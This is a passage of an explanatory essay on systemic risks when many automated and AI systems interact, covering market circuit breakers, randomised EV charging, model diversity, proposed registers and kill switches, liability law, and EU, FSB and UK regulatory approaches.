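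American regulators lowered that threshold in 2013. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. Individual shares also have price bands. Shares in most large companies can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

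The 7% rule stopped the market four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. But nobody could observe the same days without the halts, and the exchanges were judging their own rule.

The pauses for single shares worked less well on 24 August 2015, when almost 1,300 of them stopped trading in 471 shares and funds. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it owns, because arbitrageurs trade one against the other. They could not do this safely while some of the shares were paused, and some funds fell much further than the shares they owned. Every pause followed its rule, so the problem came from how the pauses interacted with arbitrage.

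Critics of circuit breakers also argue that traders rush to sell before a halt. Suppose an investor who needs cash today can sell now at a 1% discount, or wait. Waiting costs nothing if trading continues, but if it halts, the investor must take out an emergency loan that costs 10%. Selling now is better once the chance of a halt exceeds 10%, and each such sale lowers the price and raises that chance for everyone else. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a similar market and finds that a breaker can lower prices and make them more volatile as the market nears the threshold.

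China's experience in January 2016 fits the theory. Under a new rule, a 5% fall in an index of large companies paused trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Both happened on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule. On 7 January, trading paused within 15 minutes of the opening, and the index reached the 7% limit about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day.

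The breaker was probably not the only cause. Investors were already worried about China's economy and currency, and shares fell by about another 5% on 11 January, when the rule was no longer in force. But the gap of two percentage points between the first and second triggers left little room for trading to settle after the first pause. The American gap is six points. None of the four halts in 2020 led to a second one on the same day, although the S&P 500 ended 16 March down 12%.

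A speed limit acts earlier, by making each trip around the loop take longer, which gives people time to notice a problem. But the delay has to be long compared with the time the loop normally takes. The American exchange IEX holds incoming orders for 350 millionths of a second, which reduces the fastest traders' advantage but could hardly have slowed a crash that took minutes. A delay can also do harm in a loop that corrects itself, as with the program whose late measurements made the load on a power line swing more and more widely.

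### Spreading actions out

British rules that took effect in 2022 require new home chargers to wait for a random time, normally up to ten minutes, before they follow a schedule. Suppose the two charging companies control 600 cars each, every car draws 10 kilowatts for an hour, and all 1,200 are scheduled to start at 2 a.m. With the random wait, the load climbs by about 1.2 MW a minute instead of jumping to 12 MW, which gives power stations time to respond. But after ten minutes every car is charging, and together they still overload the 10 MW line.

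The random delay has to be as long as the charging to protect the line. If each car picks one of four cheap hours at random, about 300 cars charge in each hour and draw 3 MW, rarely more than 3.3 MW. If each company instead picks one hour for its whole fleet, both companies still have a one-in-four chance of picking the same hour every night.

Staggered thresholds do the same for systems that react to a signal. In the German refit, many older solar installations that could not gradually reduce their output received different switch-off points between 50.3 and 51.5 Hz. If these points are evenly spread, a rise to 50.4 Hz disconnects about a twelfth of those installations instead of all of them.

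Staggering disconnections works well for solar panels because one rooftop system doesn't depend on its neighbour staying connected. But a common trading pause is safer than staggered ones for a fund and the shares it owns, because arbitrage between them depends on both trading at the same time.

### Different models, and some luck

Random timing does nothing about a mistake that the systems share. Reducing that risk requires the systems to make different errors, and making them differ may reduce accuracy. In the earlier example of a very large market, the traders' shared error had a variance of 0.3, with 0.2 from the models and 0.1 from common news. Splitting the traders between two equally good families of models cut that variance to 0.2.

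Suppose the second family is worse and contributes 0.6 instead of 0.2. An even split then leaves the total unchanged (0.1 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3). If only a quarter of the traders use the worse family, the total falls to 0.25. So a minority of traders with a worse model can make the market more accurate, as long as its mistakes are different. Those traders bear the cost of their larger errors, while everyone shares the benefit, so few firms would volunteer to use the worse model.

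A second supplier also protects against outages, but firms' plans for switching can fail if many firms switch at once. Suppose three companies each serve a third of the banks' demand for language models, and each can serve at most 40%. Any single bank can easily switch suppliers, but if one supplier fails, the other two would each have to serve 50%, which is more than they can handle. Lewis Silkin reports that firms in Britain's October 2026 survey rated many of their cloud suppliers as both critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested an exit plan.

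The philosopher Kathleen Creel proposed adding some randomness to the screening of job applicants. Suppose an employer's program rejects 720 of 1,000 applicants, including 20 who would have been good. If the employer interviews a random tenth of those rejected, it holds 72 extra interviews and meets, on average, two of the 20. Applicants gain more when several employers do this. If five employers share the program and each interviews a random tenth of those it rejects, someone wrongly rejected by all five has a 41% chance of at least one interview (1 − 0.9⁵), compared with none before.

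The employer can find more good applicants through the extra interviews by choosing people just below the cut-off. If half of the 20 good applicants who were rejected are among the top 120 rejected applicants, interviewing 72 of those 120 finds about six good ones. But the other ten, whom the program misjudged most badly, then have no chance of an interview.

### Registers, licences and shutoffs

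The remedies so far depend on someone knowing which systems are on the line or in the market. Chiodo and Müller propose a public register that would state what each important system does, who controls it and where it operates. Thresholds for scale and risk would exempt small companies, which could still look up the large systems around them. Chiodo and Müller also propose licensing the people or companies that develop and deploy such systems. Applicants would have to pass a test on safe development and could later lose their licence if their work caused harm.

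They argue for partial coverage by calculating that a register of 10% of systems reduces the number of hidden interactions by 19%, and that dealing with 70% of systems deals with 91% of interactions. They count a pair of systems as solved when either one is covered (1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and 1 − 0.3² = 0.91). If an analyst needs to know about both systems to foresee the problem, a register of 10% of systems covers only 1% of pairs, and a register of 70% covers 49%.

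The more favourable figures fit another of their proposals, a mandatory device that slows or stops a program when its behaviour suddenly changes. When two parties interact, such a device can work even if only one of them has it, just as the book's price collapsed after one bookseller switched off its program. It is less reliable in larger groups. If three companies each put 6 MW on the 10 MW line and one stops, the line is still overloaded by 2 MW.

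The trigger is also hard to set. Chiodo and Müller suggest that a limit of $1 million in trades a minute could have saved Knight Capital. But Knight normally handled roughly a tenth of all trading in American shares, or tens of millions of dollars a minute, so the limit would have stopped its ordinary business every day. A check for orders that no customer had placed would have been more useful.

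When many shutoffs trip together, they can add to the danger instead of reducing it, as with the German solar installations and the Virginia data centres. A law requiring every program to stop at the same sign of trouble could have the same effect on a market. Slowing down gradually, which Chiodo and Müller also allow for, is less dangerous than stopping.

Licensing would do the least to reduce the risk from interactions. Both charging companies could have passed any reasonable licensing test, and a regulator could revoke a licence only after deciding who was at fault for the overload.

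### Fewer systems or more kinds of system?

Halving the number of systems cuts the number of pairs to about a quarter. Chiodo and Müller use this mainly to argue that regulators should bring systems under control, but it also seems to be a reason to have fewer systems. That conflicts with the case for diversity, because each remaining system would serve more people.

Suppose 20 different programs each control 5% of the electric cars in a region, and the grid can cope if up to a quarter of the cars start charging at the wrong time. Each program has a 1% chance a year of a fault that makes all of its cars do this. A blackout would require at least six programs to fail at the same time, and the chance that six or more fail even in the same year is about one in 30 million. If only two programs each controlled half the cars, a fault in either would cause a blackout, and the chance of that would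 be 2% a year.

Interactions make having more programs riskier. If each pair of programs also has a 0.1% chance a year of clashing in a way that causes a blackout, the 190 pairs among 20 programs bring the risk to 17%, while a single pair adds almost nothing to the 2%. If the chance for each pair is 0.01%, the two arrangements are about equally risky, at roughly 2% each. If the chance is lower still, having 20 programs is safer. The choice therefore depends on whether clashes or shared faults are more likely, and for most real systems nobody has measured either.

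Part of the conflict disappears if the systems share an interface but differ internally. For example, twenty companies can each write their own charging program and all sign the same assume-guarantee contract with the grid operator. The shared contract is still a single point of failure, as the 50.2 Hz rule was, so it needs more testing than any of the programs.

### Who pays when every system complied?

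Suppose the overload on the 10 MW line destroys a family's freezer. Courts usually begin by asking whether the damage would have happened without the defendant. If two companies each run a 6 MW controller, removing either one would have prevented the overload, so both companies are causes. With three such controllers, removing any one still leaves 12 MW, so each company can truthfully argue that the freezer would have failed anyway. Many legal systems avoid this problem by asking whether a defendant contributed materially to the harm.

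A claim for negligence also requires a failure to take reasonable care. A company whose program met its specification, passed its tests and followed the law has a good defense, unless it should have known about the other programs. A register would weaken that defense, because the company could have looked those programs up. This may be a more practical use for a register than predicting every interaction.

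The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and treats software as a product. A claimant has to show that the product was defective, but not that the company was careless. In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover all of it from any one of them. It is unclear whether two rival charging programs on one line count as used together. The directive covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a rejected job applicant or a customer who paid too much cannot claim under it. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI in 2025.

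The companies would then have to divide the bill. Suppose A draws 8 MW and B draws 4 MW, which overloads the line by 2 MW. If they divide the bill by load, A pays two-thirds. Another method, the Shapley value, averages what each company adds to the overload when it arrives first and when it arrives second. Each adds nothing when first and 2 MW when second, so each would pay half. Neither method is wrong, and settling the split in a contract before the line fails can cost less than going to court afterwards.

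The owner of the line may be the best party to hold responsible, because it alone sees the total load and can refuse a connection. Financial exchanges have long had similar duties.

### European rules for the part and the whole

The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, which have applied since January 2018, place duties on both trading firms and exchanges. A firm must limit the orders its programs can send, keep a kill function that cancels all its open orders, and test its systems every year with twice their recent peak traffic. That test increases the firm's own activity but doesn't simulate how other firms would respond. The exchange, which looks at the whole market, must be able to halt trading when prices move sharply and to identify which orders came from algorithms. Since a 2024 amendment, exchanges must also publish the principles behind their halts.

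The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates one system at a time. It classes software for recruitment, credit scoring and welfare decisions as high-risk, and requires its providers to manage the risks, allow for human oversight and enter the system in an EU database. The database is a limited form of the register that Chiodo and Müller want, and it leaves out most trading and pricing programs. None of these duties requires an employer to find out whether the people it rejects are also being rejected everywhere else. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

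The act uses the term "systemic risk" in a different sense from the one here, to mean large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models have had to assess and reduce such risks since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. A small screening model could shut the same people out of hundreds of jobs without meeting the definition.

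A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives providers one way to comply. It singles out four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also lists a model's tendency to collude or clash with other AI systems as a possible source of risk. This makes interaction part of the assessment, but each provider still assesses only its own model and has to guess which other systems that model will interact with.

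The Digital Services Act goes further for online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year they must assess how their services, including their recommendation algorithms, could harm fundamental rights, elections, public health or children, and must then reduce those risks. Independent auditors check the work. The duty covers effects on society that no single user would notice, but again each company assesses only its own services. If a teenager sees distressing videos on three platforms, no platform has to assess their combined effect. National regulators and the Commission publish a yearly report on risks that recur across platforms. The report can reveal a shared pattern, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for the combined risk.

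### What financial regulators propose

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) on 10 June. The draft contains 12 non-binding practices for financial firms. Four concern firm-wide governance of AI, and the others cover matters such as model selection, testing, human oversight and dependence on suppliers. According to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), the FSB called for human approval of high-risk actions, such as payments above a certain size, and suggested that firms could treat AI agents as "synthetic employees".

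The final version followed on 15 October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB strengthened its advice on agents. The FSB now advises firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person, and says more intensive oversight is "critical" in higher-risk uses. It dropped the comparison between agents and employees because agents do not reason like humans and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways.

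According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the draft warned that shared models and reliance on a few suppliers could make institutions behave alike and deepen a downturn. But a bank that follows every practice in the draft can manage only its own dependence on a supplier, not how many competitors use the same one. Approval thresholds have a similar limit, because they apply to each transfer separately. If a person must approve transfers above £10,000, the agents of 1,000 customers can each move £9,000 out of a bank in the same minute, and £9 million leaves without anyone's approval.

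In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, the Bank of England's deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches to "limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She raised this as a research question, along with whether developers could build public policy goals into trading agents. She also called it unrealistic to rely on a human to check everything agents do, which is in tension with the FSB's later emphasis on human approval.

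A switch that stopped only AI traders would have two problems. Exchanges can tell which orders come from algorithms, but not which language model advised a person who placed an order by hand. Stopping the programs would also remove buyers. In the Flash Crash, high-frequency traders softened the fall at first by buying, and stopping them then could have made the fall steeper. Halting everyone avoids both problems but brings back the risk that traders rush to sell before the halt.

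### Reporting accidents and near misses

Regulators can improve such rules only if they learn what goes wrong. New British rules on reporting operational incidents apply from 18 March 2027, according to Forvis Mazars' *FCA new rules for reporting operational incidents and third parties*. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that regulators expect most firms to send an initial report of a serious incident within 24 hours. The rules do not require firms to report near misses, though firms may mention them to their supervisors.

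On 19 October 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) seemed to go further. According to Legal 500, FCA chief data officer Jessica Rusu said that reporting would extend to significant AI failures and near misses, and called near-miss reporting for agents a regulatory priority. It is not yet clear how this fits with rules that exclude near misses.

Near misses are useful to study because accidents are rare, but a firm may not recognise one that involves other firms. If the two charging controllers together draw 9.9 MW on a 10 MW line, each company sees nothing unusual that night, and only the line's operator can see that the line nearly reached its limit. Reports from individual firms would therefore need to be combined with reports from exchanges, networks and large suppliers, with timestamps precise enough to match events across them.

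### The case that existing rules are enough

The FCA does not think AI needs separate rules for now. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told Parliament's Treasury Committee on 13 October that the priority was to make full use of existing powers, Legal 500 reports. In its published examples of good practice, the FCA likewise tells firms to apply the existing framework, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). Senior managers remain personally accountable for what their firms' systems do. The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry body, similarly told the FSB that guidance should stay proportionate and technology-neutral, and warned against turning examples of good practice into prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026).

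This view has strengths. Detailed rules about today's agents could be out of date within a year. Existing law also dealt with the clearest case of a single firm's failure. Knight Capital paid a $12 million penalty in 2013 under an American rule that requires firms to control their own market access, and the rule did not mention AI.

In January 2026, members of the Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England and the FCA for a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to "potential serious harm", Computer Weekly reports. The Bank rejected the description and pointed to its scenario work and simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Rathi has conceded that the regulatory boundary may eventually have to move, because AI tools that give general financial information fall outside it. The Paypers' *FCA sets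 out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that only 40% of consumers realise they have no recourse if they act on such a tool's advice.

The argument for relying on existing rules is strongest where some of them already cover the whole system. A circuit breaker stops trading whether the sellers are people, simple programs or language models, so AI doesn't require a special version. Holding senior managers accountable works much less well against a joint failure, because each manager can show that their own firm complied. Outside finance, often no organisation can intervene across the whole system. An exchange can halt a market and a grid operator can refuse a connection, but no authority sees all the employers that reject the same applicant.
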